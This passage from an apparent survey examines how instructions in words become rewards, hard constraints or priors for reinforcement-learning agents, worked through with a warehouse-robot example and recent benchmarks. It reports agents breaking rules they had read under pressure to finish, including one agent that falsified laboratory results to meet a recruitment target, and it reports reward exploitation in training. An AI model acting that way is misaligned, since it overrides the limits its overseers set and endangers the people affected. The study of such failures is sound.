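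Each model improved most on benchmarks that resembled its own reward. The changes on the last two benchmarks are small, so the collapse in length is stronger evidence that IFTrain's reward no longer tracked how well the model did the task. A developer who looked only at IFBench would have seen a 16-point gain and could have missed this problem.

The two datasets also differ in topic and format. Goldstein and colleagues partly controlled for this with a version of LIFT-Train that had no outlines and stated its requirements in the same style as IFTrain. The answers stayed good there too, which supports the view that the content criteria made the difference. IFTrain's creators had noticed a similar problem and added a classifier of general answer quality to the reward. Goldstein and colleagues describe their comparison as using only checkable requirements, so it may not show how well IFTrain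 works with the classifier.

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) argues that each component added to a reward gives the model something new to exploit, so sparse rewards, which have fewer components, are harder to exploit. LIFT's content criteria do add a grader that the model might learn to exploit, and that grader agreed only moderately well with people (an F1 score of 0.73, where 1 is perfect). But the LIFT results show that without those criteria, the reward gave the model no incentive to write the document.

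### When a misreading becomes the goal

Defining the objective in language saves a lot of work. People who can't program can specify a task and correct it in ordinary sentences, and developers can train models on tasks that have no automatic check. But any mistake in interpreting the words carries over into the reward. The ways to correct such a mistake depend on what information the designer keeps from sources other than the text.

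| System | How words become reward | What could reveal a misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Bahdanau and colleagues | A classifier compares states with the instruction | Examples of finished states |
| Nair and colleagues | A classifier compares two images with the instruction | Descriptions of recorded behaviour |
| Kwon and colleagues | A language model answers yes or no | Nothing during training |
| Xie and colleagues | A language model writes code | A person who watches the result |
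| Ma and colleagues | A language model writes code | The task metric |
| Gunjal and colleagues | A language model grades against a rubric | Reference answers used to write the rubric |

Suppose the designers of the warehouse robot turn "deliver red boxes" into a reward of 1 for each red box and 0 for each blue one, and disconnect the scanner. As before, the manager wants red boxes in 90% of cases and blue in 10%. If the manager wants blue, the robot still delivers red boxes and receives the full reward for each, though the scanner would have rewarded only 20% of them. Further training doesn't change this, because the reward is always higher for red boxes. Averaged over both cases, the scanner would have rewarded 74% of deliveries, as calculated earlier for a red box.

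Now suppose the designers keep the scanner out of training but use it to check the first ten deliveries. If it rewards four or fewer of them, the designers change the reward function to blue. With this rule, they catch about 97% of the cases in which the manager wanted blue, and wrongly reject the instruction in about 0.6% of those in which the manager wanted red. After the check, the average rises to about 79%, close to the 80% the robot could achieve if it always knew the right colour.

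The check works because the scanner provides information about the task that doesn't come from the manager's sentence, unlike a language model that grades against that sentence. A faulty scanner could still lead the designers to abandon a correct instruction.

A signal also becomes less useful as a check once the designers optimise for it. If they choose among 400 reward programs by scanner score, the best score may be due to luck or a weakness in the scanner. They would need to test the chosen program on new deliveries to rule out luck, but finding a weakness in the scanner would require a different kind of measurement, such as having a person look in the boxes.

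## Instructions as hard limits on reward seeking

An instruction can also limit how the agent may earn reward without changing the reward function. "Never drive through the closed aisle" rules out some ways of delivering boxes without telling the warehouse robot which boxes to deliver. Such a limit is useful when the reward measures deliveries well but doesn't measure damage along the way.

### Budgets and multipliers

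The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process. It adds a cost function c(s, a), which gives a positive number when an action breaks the limit and zero otherwise, and a budget d. In the notation of *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), the agent looks for the policy π that

maximises J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where J_R(π) is the expected total reward and J_C(π) the expected total cost.

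A common way to find this policy is the Lagrange multiplier method, which the survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes. It replaces the limit with a price λ on each unit of cost, and adjusts the price during training. The combined objective is

J_R(π) − λ[J_C(π) − d], with λ ≥ 0.

Training repeats three steps:

1. The agent acts under its current policy, and the program estimates J_R and J_C from the results.
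2. The learning algorithm changes the policy to increase J_R − λJ_C.
3. The program adds η(J_C − d) to λ, where η is a step size. The price therefore rises when the agent is over budget and falls when it is under budget, but never below zero.

Suppose the scanner rewards 80% of blue boxes and 20% of red ones, and the manager allows the robot to deliver blue boxes on at most 10% of its trips. Each blue box counts as 1 toward the limit, so d is 0.1 per trip. A blue box earns 0.6 more than a red one on average, so the robot delivers only blue boxes while λ is below 0.6 and only red ones when it is above. With η = 0.25, λ rises by 0.225 after each round of blue boxes and passes 0.6 after three rounds. It then falls by 0.025 after each round of red ones. In the long run, the robot delivers blue boxes in one round out of ten, which meets the limit on average. A fixed λ would not do this reliably,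 because at any value other than 0.6 the robot would always deliver the same color.

### Penalties, constraints and zero priors

A fixed penalty is part of the reward, so a large enough gain can outweigh it. Suppose a shortcut through a closed aisle would earn the robot 8 more reward, and the designer subtracts 5 for each violation. The robot still gains 3, so it takes the shortcut. A penalty of 10 would stop it, but only until the gain exceeded 10. A constraint with a violation budget of zero limits the robot to policies that never enter the aisle, however large the gain.

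*SafeDojo* (2026), which trains robots under safety limits, also objects that under a fixed penalty, an agent can still prefer high-reward behaviour that exceeds those limits. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2020) points out that a very large penalty can destabilise training or produce an agent that does not move.

Giving a task zero prior probability changes what the agent believes but doesn't forbid any action. Suppose the manager says "deliver red boxes", and the robot starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the task is to deliver red boxes rather than blue ones. If the first four red boxes earn no reward, the odds fall to 9 to 256, so a robot that updates its beliefs is 97% sure that the task is to deliver blue boxes.

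| After four unrewarded red boxes | Penalty of 0.5 per blue box | Zero budget for blue boxes | Zero prior for the blue task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the task is blue | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0 |
| Next delivery, with both colours on the shelf | Blue | Red | Red |
| Next delivery, with only blue boxes left | Blue | None | Blue |

The robot with the penalty expects 0.28 from a blue box after the penalty and 0.22 from a red one, so it prefers blue. The robot with the zero prior expects 0.8 from a red box, so it prefers red. But when the red boxes run out, it delivers a blue one for an expected reward of 0.2, since that is better than nothing. Only the constrained robot leaves the blue boxes alone in both cases. It can also tell the manager that the instruction is probably wrong, which the robot with the zero prior has no reason to do.

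### Hazard-World

Yang and colleagues wanted people to be able to set limits in ordinary sentences instead of writing cost functions. In 2020, they built Hazard-World, a set of grid worlds and simulated robot tasks in which an agent collects rewards while obeying a written limit. Online workers wrote the limits, and the final collection had 984 for the grid and 2,381 for the robot. There are three types:

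- A budgetary limit caps the number of visits to a kind of square, such as five steps on lava.
- A relational limit sets a minimum distance, such as staying more than two steps away from water.
- A sequential limit takes effect after some event, as in "Make sure you don't walk on water after walking on grass."

Their agent for the grid has two networks. The first, the constraint interpreter, takes as input the sentence and the agent's view of the nearby squares. It produces a mask that marks the squares it predicts are forbidden with a 1 and the rest with a 0. It also estimates how many violations the sentence allows. For sequential limits, it keeps a memory of where the agent has been. The second network, the policy, receives the view, the mask and a running count of how far the agent is over the allowed number of violations, and chooses a move.

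The researchers first trained the interpreter on data from an agent that moved at random, using the true cost function to supply the correct masks and budgets. They then trained the policy with an algorithm that alternates between changing the policy to earn more reward and moving it back to one that meets the limit.

In the main grid test, the maps and sentences were new, and picking up a key now lost 3 points instead of earning them. The agent received no cost signal. Across Hazard-World, it earned up to 11 times as much reward as the comparison agents and reduced violations by a factor of up to 1.8. The reward figure is partly due to a weak comparison, because a single network that processed the view and the sentence together usually failed to learn the new task. Separating the two networks also let the researchers impose several limits at once by adding up their masks. They acknowledge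 that Hazard-World was still far from solved.

### Inferring costs without a cost function

Training the interpreter still required someone to program the true costs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) removed that requirement. GPT-3.5 condenses the limit into a short, clear sentence, and a program uses templates to describe the agent's situation in words. A smaller language model then converts both texts into vectors, and the system counts a violation if the vectors are similar enough. The Lagrange multiplier method uses these predicted violations as its costs.

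On a grid with scattered hazards, the system detected 98.0% of violations, and 89.8% of the steps it flagged were real violations. In some tasks, the agent broke its limit less often than agents trained on the true costs. Lou and colleagues suggest that false alarms taught it to avoid actions that were risky but allowed. On a harder map, which had a single safe path through lava, it still committed 3.2 violations per episode, compared with 6.8 without the condensing step. The method also shifts some of the expert work to writing the templates, which have to mention whatever the limit is about.

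### Assigning blame across a trajectory

A system that judges one situation at a time can't enforce "After you touch lava, don't step on grass!" because whether a step on grass is allowed depends on whether the agent has already touched lava. *From Text to Trajectory* (Dong, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) addressed this by training one network to represent the agent's whole path and another to represent the sentence, so that a path's representation ends up close to those of the limits it breaks.

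If the cost arrives only at the final step, when the violation occurs, the agent may never learn that stepping on lava earlier made the grass dangerous. The system therefore also predicts a smaller cost for each earlier step, based on how closely the path so far matches the sentence. In one example, the agent had 20 health points and lost 3 on lava and 2 on grass. The system gave steps on lava a higher cost than steps on grass, and the costs grew as the agent came closer to dying.

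| Share of episodes with a violation | Grid | Simulated robot |
|---|---|---|
| No limit in training | 88% | 32% |
| Hand-written cost at the violation | 61% | 26% |
| Predicted cost at the violation | 56% | 35% |
| Predicted cost spread over earlier steps | 28% | 19% |

The last three rows use the Lagrange multiplier method. The hand-written costs were correct, so the poor results with them suggest that the agent received them too late to learn which of its actions had caused them. Spreading the cost didn't reduce the reward in either environment compared with the hand-written version. But the best agent still broke its limit in more than a quarter of the grid episodes, and Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not eliminate violations.

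### Limits on large models and language agents

These systems worked in small simulated environments, but researchers have also applied the same framework to much larger models. *Physical AI* describes SafeVLA, which trains a model that turns images and instructions into robot movements. SafeVLA reportedly reduced safety violations without reducing task success. *SafeDojo* trains a similar model partly inside a learned simulation, where violations cause no physical damage.

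For language models, *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) treats each choice of word as an action and harmful behaviour as a cost. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) describes Safe RLHF, a 2023 method that trains a cost model on comparisons of which of two answers is safer, then trains the language model to maximise the reward minus λ times the predicted cost. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses a multiplier that rises when the expected cost exceeds a threshold set by the user.

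Chua, Wang and Yao (2025), in *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, tried to learn the limits themselves from examples of good and bad behaviour. They tested this on a five-by-five grid with one danger zone at first and two later. An agent built on the small language model DistilBERT never entered a danger zone, but it reached the goal only 20% of the time, and an agent that seldom gets anywhere can easily avoid danger. With a hand-written limit, the same kind of agent reached the goal 90% of the time and had fewer than 0.1 violations per episode. There were only ten trials, and the averages and spreads are consistent with the learned-limit agent always succeeding in two of them and never in the other eight.

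Many language agents receive their limits only as text, and no program tracks violations while they work. In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested how well such limits hold by giving 12 open models office tasks that they could complete only by breaking a rule. One example was a payment that lacked one of two required signatures. The user had no authority to lift the rule, so the right response was to stop and report.

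| Average share of runs that broke the rule | Rule in the user's instruction | Rule in an internal document |
|---|---|---|
| No pressure to finish | 4.7% | 32.2% |
| Told to continue until the task was done | 8.5% | 43.6% |

When agents under pressure violated document rules, the text of the rule had already appeared on their screen in 98.3% of cases. In 87 of a sample of 98 of these runs, the agent had written the rule in its reasoning before acting. Violation rates under the same conditions ranged from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b. These figures don't estimate how often agents break rules in ordinary work, because every task forced a choice between the rule and the goal. But they do show that a model can read a prohibition, understand it well enough to repeat it, and still weigh it against finishing the task.

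Stating a limit in an agent's prompt doesn't always stop the agent from violating it. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) placed ethical and legal limits in the system prompt and then set a performance target. One agent had to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial but found only 30, so it changed the laboratory results of 25 others to get them through the screening program. Across 12 models, the share of runs with deliberate violations ranged from 0.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20, and nine models were at 25% or higher. The 0.0% result doesn't prove that the limits were hard for that model, because with 40 scenarios, a true failure rate of up to about 9% of scenarios would be statistically compatible with it.

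### How a hard limit becomes soft

A budget above zero permits some violations. This makes sense for wear on a pair of shoes, but the budget limits only the average, not how the violations are distributed. If the robot may deliver one blue box in ten trips, it could meet this budget by delivering only blue boxes on one day in ten and none on the others. A language model with a budget of one harmful answer per 1,000 can give 1,000 harmful answers in a million and stay within it. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* notes that many researchers start from a limit on the cost of the model's outputs and relax it to a limit on expected cost to make training feasible.

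One response is to limit the conditional value at risk, the average cost of the worst runs, which Chua and colleagues include in their framework. Over the worst 10% of days, the robot that saves up its violations has a cost of 1 per trip, while one that spreads them evenly has a cost of 0.1. A budget of zero is stricter still, because costs can't be negative and so the average is zero only if violations never happen. However, the learning algorithm works with estimates and may not find a policy that meets the budget.

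An agent trained with the multiplier method also learns limits by breaking them. If the budget for blue boxes is zero and λ starts at zero, the robot in the earlier example delivers blue boxes for three rounds before λ passes 0.6. With 100 trips per round, that is 300 forbidden deliveries. If blue boxes became more valuable later in training, the robot would deliver them again until λ rose enough to outweigh their new value. To train the interpreter, Yang and colleagues had their agent wander at random for 5,000 episodes, breaking limits along the way. Such violations do no harm in a grid world, but they would be unacceptable for a real robot working near people.

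Training in simulation avoids some of this damage. Another option is to keep safety control separate from reward seeking. *Physical AI* gives the example of Recovery RL, which uses earlier recordings to learn which states are risky. For the warehouse robot, the designer could lock the gripper whenever the camera detects a blue box. The robot then couldn't pick up a box detected as blue, whatever the reward, but the lock would fail whenever a blue box was misidentified as red.

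Misread text has the same effect. If a system detects 98% of violations, the agent is not penalized for the other 2%. When those violations earn extra reward, training can make them more common, so the detection rate measured beforehand may be too high. False alarms make the agent avoid things it was allowed to do. In the path-based system by Dong and colleagues, about one in five reported violations was a false alarm.

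An agent can read an instruction correctly and still fail in a situation that nobody foresaw. If the manager says "never touch a blue box" and one falls in front of the fire exit, the robot will leave it there. If a leaking green box arrives, the robot will pick it up, because the manager didn't mention green. Lou and colleagues raise this problem for programmed costs, whose designer would have to know every harmful object in advance. Someone writing an instruction has to foresee the same things, unless the agent can infer the purpose of the rule, in which case it may infer the wrong one.

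### When a prohibition should ignore reward

The best argument for making a prohibition immune to reward evidence is that reward is often no evidence about the reason for the prohibition. Suppose the manager bans blue boxes because their contents are under a safety recall, and the scanner is equally likely to reward a blue box whether or not there is a recall. By Bayes' rule, even 1,000 rewarded blue boxes should leave the robot's belief in the recall unchanged. Similarly, in the missing-signature case in *Unfinished-Bench*, completing the payment provides no evidence that the second person would have approved it.

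If the manager instead bans blue boxes because he thinks customers want red ones, rewards are evidence about whether he is right, and the designer has to decide how much evidence should be enough to override the ban. The designer may still want an absolute ban if a single violation could do irreversible harm, since the evidence might come too late, or if the reward itself may be faulty.

If customers want blue boxes after all, the robot loses 0.6 per delivery for as long as the ban on them lasts. If managers name the wrong colour in 10% of cases, the average loss is 0.06 per delivery. That may be acceptable for preventing a serious accident, but not for enforcing a guess about customers' tastes.

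It also matters whether the agent can discover the mistake without breaking the rule. The warehouse robot can, because getting no reward for red boxes is evidence that the task calls for blue ones. The video-game player who was wrongly warned about green blocks could find out only by ignoring the warning, so some mistaken bans can last indefinitely unless someone else corrects them.

But a ban that reward can't override doesn't have to be permanent. A constrained robot can keep updating its beliefs. If four red boxes earn no reward, it can report that the manager probably wants blue and wait for him to lift the ban. This works only if the robot doesn't lift the ban itself and someone with the authority to lift it reads the report. For each absolute prohibition, the designer should therefore specify who can change it and what the agent should do while waiting for an answer.

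## How much reward evidence it should take to overrule an instruction

No amount of reward evidence overrules an absolute prohibition. If an instruction is only evidence about the task, however, the designer has to decide its prior strength, meaning how much contrary reward evidence the agent needs before it abandons the instructed task. We assume for now that the observed reward reflects what the manager wants, though it may be noisy, as in the red-box example. A faulty reward channel would change how much evidence the agent should need.

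### The evidence needed grows with the logarithm of the odds

Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of red by a factor for each delivery. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log(posterior odds) = log(prior odds) + the sum of log(likelihood ratio) over all deliveries.

In the red-box example, each delivery shifts the log odds by log 4 toward either red or blue. The robot switches when the net number of results that favour blue (unrewarded red boxes and rewarded blue ones) exceeds log(prior odds) / log 4. For prior odds of 9 to 1, the threshold is about 1.6, so two unrewarded red boxes were enough earlier.

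The table assumes the robot always delivers the more probable colour. The third and fourth columns are averages for a manager who wants blue, and the last column is for one who wants red.

| Prior probability of red | Net results for blue needed to switch | Red boxes among the first ten deliveries | Total reward lost, however long the robot works | Chance of ever switching wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
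| 0.90 | 2 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 6.3% |
| 0.99 | 4 | 6.5 | 4.3 | 0.4% |
| 0.999 | 5 | 7.6 | 5.3 | 0.1% |
| 0.999999 | 10 | 10 | 10.3 | About 1 in a million |
| 1.0 | Never switches | 10 | 0.6 per delivery, without limit | 0 |

The prior in the fourth row is a thousand times closer to 1.0 than the prior in the third, but overruling it takes only twice as much evidence. At a prior of 1.0 the odds are infinite, so no finite amount of evidence can overcome them.

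As with the trained robots, the best prior matches how often instructions are right. If managers name the wrong colour 10% of the time, a robot with a prior of 0.90 loses an average of 0.31 rewards per manager, counting both wrong instructions and unlucky results after correct ones. It loses 0.44 with a prior of 0.99 and 0.43 with a prior of 0.75. The designer doesn't need a precise estimate of the error rate, because the robot behaves identically for any prior between 0.80 and 0.94.

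The number of deliveries also depends on how noisy the reward is. With reward rates of 0.8 and 0.2, a robot that starts at 0.90 needs an average of 3.3 deliveries before it first switches when the manager wants blue. With rates of 0.55 and 0.45, it would need a net 11 results for blue, which would take about 110 deliveries. A rule like "ignore the instruction after five failures" would therefore make the robot switch too late at the first pair of rates and far too early at the second.

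Shufaro, Benor and Mannor (2026), in *The Value of Mechanistic Priors in Sequential Decision Making*, prove a related lower bound on the reward lost to a confident but wrong prior. The bound applies to learners that choose an option at least as often as any less probable one. For some problems, the reward such a learner loses before it identifies the best option grows at least in proportion to the log odds against that option.

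In their example, a simulated doctor chooses among eight doses of a cancer drug. The prior assigns a probability of 0.8 to a wrong dose, and each wrong choice lowers expected reward by 0.2. The bound implies about 30 wrong doses if the doctor must identify the best one with 99% confidence, and about 15 if 90% is enough. The prior matters less here than the required confidence, since raising the wrong dose's prior probability to 0.98 would add only about eight wrong doses to the 30.

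### When a wrong prior corrects itself

If the manager wants blue, each delivery lowers the log odds of red by 0.83 on average. The prior determines where the log odds start but not how fast they fall, so enough deliveries will overcome any finite starting point. *Priors Matter* (van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan, 2025) cites the general result, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, which states that the prior's influence fades as data accumulate if certain regularity conditions hold.

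This argument assumes that the agent keeps collecting evidence that distinguishes the tasks. Suppose red boxes earned a reward half the time under both tasks, while blue boxes kept their rates of 0.8 and 0.2. A robot that is 90% sure of red would expect an average reward of 0.5 from a red box and 0.26 from a blue one. It would deliver red boxes forever and learn nothing about which task is correct, even though it gave the true task, blue, a 10% chance at the start. The video-game players who avoided harmless green blocks were in a similar position.

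Thompson sampling avoids this trap because it occasionally tries a blue box. But with a prior of 0.001 for blue, its first informative result would take about 1,000 deliveries, compared with ten for a prior of 0.1. The wait grows in proportion to the odds against blue, while the amount of evidence needed grows only with the logarithm of those odds.

This may help explain why some results show a poor prior doing much more harm. In simulations with two actions and 10,000 steps, *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* (2015) found that the reward lost grew with √(1/p), where p is the prior probability of the true model. Cutting p from 0.01 to 0.0001 would then multiply the loss by ten. In the original red-box example, where both colours are informative, the same cut would raise the net results needed from four to seven.

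### Short tasks and a bound on the loss

A task may end before the robot has enough reward evidence to overrule a wrong instruction. Given a wrong instruction, a robot with a prior of 0.99 delivers red boxes on 6.5 of its first ten trips on average, and one with a prior of 0.999999 delivers them on all ten. If the manager gives a new order every ten deliveries, the second robot behaves as if its prior were 1.0.

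Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, make the same point about a news website that can recommend only a few articles before a new visitor leaves. They prove a bound for such short tasks. If Thompson sampling uses a wrong prior P′ in place of the true prior P, its expected total reward changes by at most

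2H² · TV(P, P′) · B.

H is the horizon, here the number of choices in one task. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the two priors' probabilities for any event. With only two tasks, it is the difference in the probability of red, so priors of 0.90 and 0.91 have a distance of 0.01. B is the largest possible gap between the average rewards of the best and worst actions.

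For H = 10, TV = 0.01 and B = 1, the bound is 2 × 100 × 0.01 × 1 = 2. Any agent could lose at most 10 over ten choices, so this is a useful guarantee. In the red-box example, B is 0.6, so the bound is 1.2 and the maximum possible loss is 6.

The horizon H appears twice in the proof. The small error in the prior can affect each choice, so the probability that the two versions of the agent ever act differently is at most 2H · TV. If they do, the bound assumes the largest possible loss, B, on each of the H choices, for a total of H · B. It does not account for the agent learning from later rewards.

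That makes the bound uninformative for long horizons. With TV = 0.01 and B = 1, it reaches 50 at a horizon of 50, the most an agent could lose. At a horizon of 100 it is 200, twice the possible loss. If the robot assigns a probability of 0.99 when the correct probability is 0.90, the bound is uninformative after five deliveries.

Simchowitz and colleagues also show that, in the worst case, the loss does grow with the square of the horizon. They construct priors for which the loss is about H² · TV / 2, a quarter of the upper bound with B = 1. Their construction has far more actions than the agent has time to try, so it applies better to choosing from a large catalogue of articles than to choosing between two colours of box.

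The bound applies to the average loss over tasks drawn from the true prior. A designer can use it to estimate the loss from assuming that 9% of instructions are wrong when the real figure is 10%, but not a robot's loss after one particular wrong instruction. It also doesn't cover the robot that always picks the more probable colour, because a tiny change in belief near 0.5 can reverse that robot's choice. It does cover other algorithms whose choices change gradually with their beliefs, but with a larger constant.

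### Four ways to set prior strength

A designer who knows how often instructions are wrong can put that rate into the speaker model. Otherwise, the designer can use one of several methods to directly adjust how much weight the agent gives the instruction relative to reward evidence.

| Method | What the designer sets | Influence of the language after many truthful rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the prior to a power | The exponent | Fades |
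| Count the instruction as pseudo-observations | Their number | Fades |
| Weight the language source by its accuracy | How quickly errors reduce the weight | Depends on whether the source keeps adding advice |
| Penalise departures from a language-derived policy | The price of departing, α | Remains unless α shrinks |

Raising the prior to a power multiplies its log odds by the exponent. A power of 0.5 turns odds of 9 to 1 into 3 to 1, and the robot then switches after one unrewarded red box. A power of 2 turns the same odds into 81 to 1, and the robot switches after four. A power of zero removes the instruction's influence. If the prior for red is exactly 1.0, no positive power will let the robot switch.

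To change how much reward evidence it takes to overrule an instruction, the designer has to adjust the instruction's prior without scaling the reward evidence too. Van der Vaart and colleagues study tempering, which instead raises the whole posterior to a power. This scales the prior and the evidence equally, so a robot that picks the more probable colour still switches at the same point. Tempering would affect an agent that uses Thompson sampling, which tries unlikely tasks less often when its posterior is sharper. In their tests on small video games, sharper posteriors earned more reward, contrary to what the theory predicts for a correct model.

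Pseudo-observations are imaginary results that the agent counts alongside real ones. A designer might treat "deliver red boxes" as ten earlier deliveries of red boxes, eight of them rewarded. That is a net six results in favour of red, each of which multiplies the odds by 4, giving odds of 4⁶, or 4,096 to 1. The original odds of 9 to 1 are equivalent to only about 1.6 such results. Doubling the number of imaginary deliveries squares the odds and doubles the contrary evidence needed to overrule the instruction.

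The same number can be negligible in another setting. *Structure, Not Belief* (Kakaria, Kataria and Kotawala, 2026) reports simulations in which a learner chose several options per round from a list of 25 or 50, for 2,500 rounds. Giving each recommended option five imaginary successes never made a difference, whether the recommendations were good or random. The real results soon outnumbered the imaginary ones.

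### An inverted prior at three strengths

*ParetoBandit* (Taberner-Miller, 2026) varied both the quality and strength of a prior. The paper's program sends each user request to one of several language models and learns from a score for each answer. Its priors come from past scores rather than from language, so the experiment tests prior strength in general.

The test used 1,824 requests and three models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Large and Gemini-2.5-Pro), with DeepSeek-R1 as the grader. One prior used representative past data. Another, the inverted prior, used the same data but swapped the scores of the weakest model, Llama, and the strongest, Gemini. The table gives the median regret over 20 runs, which was 78.2 without a prior.

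| Prior | Worth 10 observations | Worth 100 observations | Worth 1,000 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative data | 65.2 | 61.9 | 55.5 |
| Inverted data | 78.2 | 89.9 | 106.9 |

Raising the strength from 10 to 1,000 lowered median regret by 9.7 with the good prior and raised it by 28.7 with the inverted one. On these medians, the stronger setting is the better choice if the prior is inverted in fewer than about a quarter of cases. Only the inverted prior did worse than no prior. Even a prior from mathematics questions alone, on which the three models scored about equally, lowered the median regret to between 60.9 and 66.7.

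Ranking the options correctly can therefore matter more for a prior than having accurate numbers. *Transfer Learning in Bandits from Unknown Adaptive Policies* (2026) shows this in a problem where the two best options earn 0.6 and 0.5 on average, and the learner allows for past averages being 0.05 too low. If the best option's past average is 0.49, it still ranks first after this allowance, and the past data keep some of their value. If its past average is 0.40, it ranks second, and the data give no benefit. An instruction that names the wrong colour resembles the second case because it ranks a wrong option first.

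Forgetting and exploration in ParetoBandit both complicate the comparison. At each step, the system multiplies the weight of old evidence, including the prior, by 0.997. By Taberner-Miller's formula, new evidence matches the weight of the prior after about 10, 87 and 461 requests at the three strengths. Without forgetting, the last figure would be 1,000, so the inverted prior might have done more damage in a system that keeps all its data. The version without a prior also explored more, and its results varied much more between runs (a standard deviation of 24.8, compared with at most 4.9 for the versions with priors). Some of the difference from the baseline may come from exploration rather than the prior.

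### Weights that follow measured accuracy

A fixed strength treats a careful adviser and a careless one alike. Pershin, Golovanov and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Gated LLM Pseudo-Observations for Online Contextual Bandits*, instead adjust the weight of a language model's advice according to how well it has predicted rewards so far. They call this calibration gating:

w = λ · exp(−η · E).

Here w is the weight of one piece of advice, where a real observation has a weight of 1. The maximum weight is λ, E is a moving average of the squared prediction errors, and η sets how sharply errors reduce the weight.

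In a news recommendation test, the learner showed a user one of five articles in each of 100 rounds and observed whether the user clicked. GPT-4o-mini predicted whether the user would have clicked on each of the other four, and the learner added these predictions to its data as pseudo-observations.

| Use of the language model | Regret after 100 rounds |
|---|---|
| None | 32 |
| Asked how likely the user is to click, constant weight of 0.1 | 26 |
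| Same question, calibration gating with λ = 0.3 and η = 10 | 33 |
| Asked what reward each article would have earned, constant weight of 0.1 | 35 |

The 19% reduction in regret came from the constant weight, while gating did slightly worse than using no language model. Pershin and colleagues attribute gating's poor result to overly aggressive gating and report that the weight fell below 0.02. But this doesn't fit the average errors they report, 0.05 to 0.08, for which their formula gives weights between 0.13 and 0.18, higher than the constant weight of 0.1. Each result also comes from a single run, so the differences could be due to chance.

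In a second environment, where the learner had to avoid poisonous mushrooms, the model's predictions were poor and raised regret from 265 to 295 or more. Gating should help most in a case like this, but Pershin and colleagues didn't test it there.

The formula also lowers an adviser's weight for noise in the reward. If an adviser correctly predicts an average reward of 0.8 per red box, each actual reward is still 1 or 0, so the average squared error is 0.16. With η = 10, this adviser keeps 20% of its maximum weight. One that predicts 0.8 when the true rate is 0.2 has an error of 0.52 and keeps about 0.6%. The gate still gives the correct adviser more weight, but the designer should subtract the error that even a perfect prediction would have.

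Kakaria and colleagues used a different gate. In their method, a language model sorts the options into groups, and the learner explores options in the same group together. The gate reduces the groups' influence when the options that have done best so far are not in the model's top group. With deliberately misleading groups, regret was 16.5% higher than without the method, and the gate cut this increase to 1.8%. But with ordinary groups from a language model, the gate also reduced the method's benefit from 18.9% to 14.1%.

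A source's accuracy can guide its weight only if the source has a track record. For the warehouse robot, this could be the manager's earlier orders. If the rewards supported 90 of the last 100, the next order would start with odds of about 9 to 1 of being right. The designer should be careful about also using rewards from the current order to set the weight. Two unrewarded red boxes already lower the odds of red through Bayes' rule, and using them again to reduce the manager's weight would count the same evidence twice.

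Repeated advice can also keep its influence indefinitely. Suppose the learner shows an article in one round out of five and receives a prediction with a weight of 0.1 in each of the other four. The predictions make up 0.4 of every 1.4 units of data, or 29%, however long the learner runs, so any bias in them remains. Pershin and colleagues propose a weight that also declines with time, which guarantees that real observations eventually dominate.

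### A penalty that does not fade with data

Language can also influence the agent's choices directly. Suppose that π_L(a) is the probability that a policy derived from the instruction would choose action a, and that Q(a) is the reward the agent expects from that action. The designer can ask for a policy π that maximises expected reward minus α times its Kullback–Leibler divergence from π_L, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. The solution is

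π(a) ∝ π_L(a) · exp(Q(a)/α).

This resembles Bayes' rule, with π_L as the prior and the exponential as the likelihood. But Q is an average, so it doesn't accumulate with more data as evidence does. More data make the estimate of Q more accurate without widening the gap between two actions' values.

Suppose π_L chooses red with probability 0.9, and the robot is certain that red boxes earn a reward of 0.2 and blue boxes 0.8. The reward gap is 0.6, so the odds of choosing blue are exp(0.6/α) to 9. With α = 1, the robot chooses blue only 17% of the time, and more deliveries would not change this. With α = 0.1, it chooses blue 98% of the time. The two colours are equally likely when α is about 0.27, which is the reward gap divided by the log odds π_L gives to red.

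The designer can make the language's influence fade by shrinking α as data accumulate. If α is 1/n after n deliveries and the estimates of Q are accurate, the exponent becomes 0.6n, and blue becomes the more likely choice after four deliveries. Early estimates are often poor, so shrinking α this fast could make the robot abandon a correct instruction because of a few unlucky results.

Kakaria and colleagues tested a related method that mixes recommendations into the choice of options. It reduced regret by 5.8% when the simulated adviser was accurate and increased it by 10.5% when the advice was random. The five imaginary successes made no difference in either case, so the method that influenced behaviour more could do more good and more harm.

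When the reward is truthful, a constant α makes the robot lose reward for as long as it works. At α = 1, it loses about 0.5 rewards per delivery, even though it knows which colour the manager wants. A designer therefore needs a reason other than uncertainty about the task to keep α constant, such as doubt about the reward itself.

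## What people and language models do when words and rewards disagree

A designer can choose how much reward evidence a Bayesian agent needs before it abandons an instruction, but people and pretrained language models already have tendencies that no designer set for this purpose. In experiments, false words often kept influencing the choices of both people and models while the rewards favoured another option.

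### A false hint about one symbol

In *Instructional control of reinforcement learning*, Doll, Jacobs and colleagues (2009) told people something false about symbols that earned rewards with different probabilities, then had them choose between the symbols. In *The Role of Frontostriatal Systems in Instructed Reinforcement Learning*, Tardiff, Graves and Thompson-Schill (2018) ran a version of this task, called the instructed probabilistic selection task, with 126 people. They analysed data from 103, excluding those who had paid too little attention or had failed to learn the symbols they were told nothing false about.

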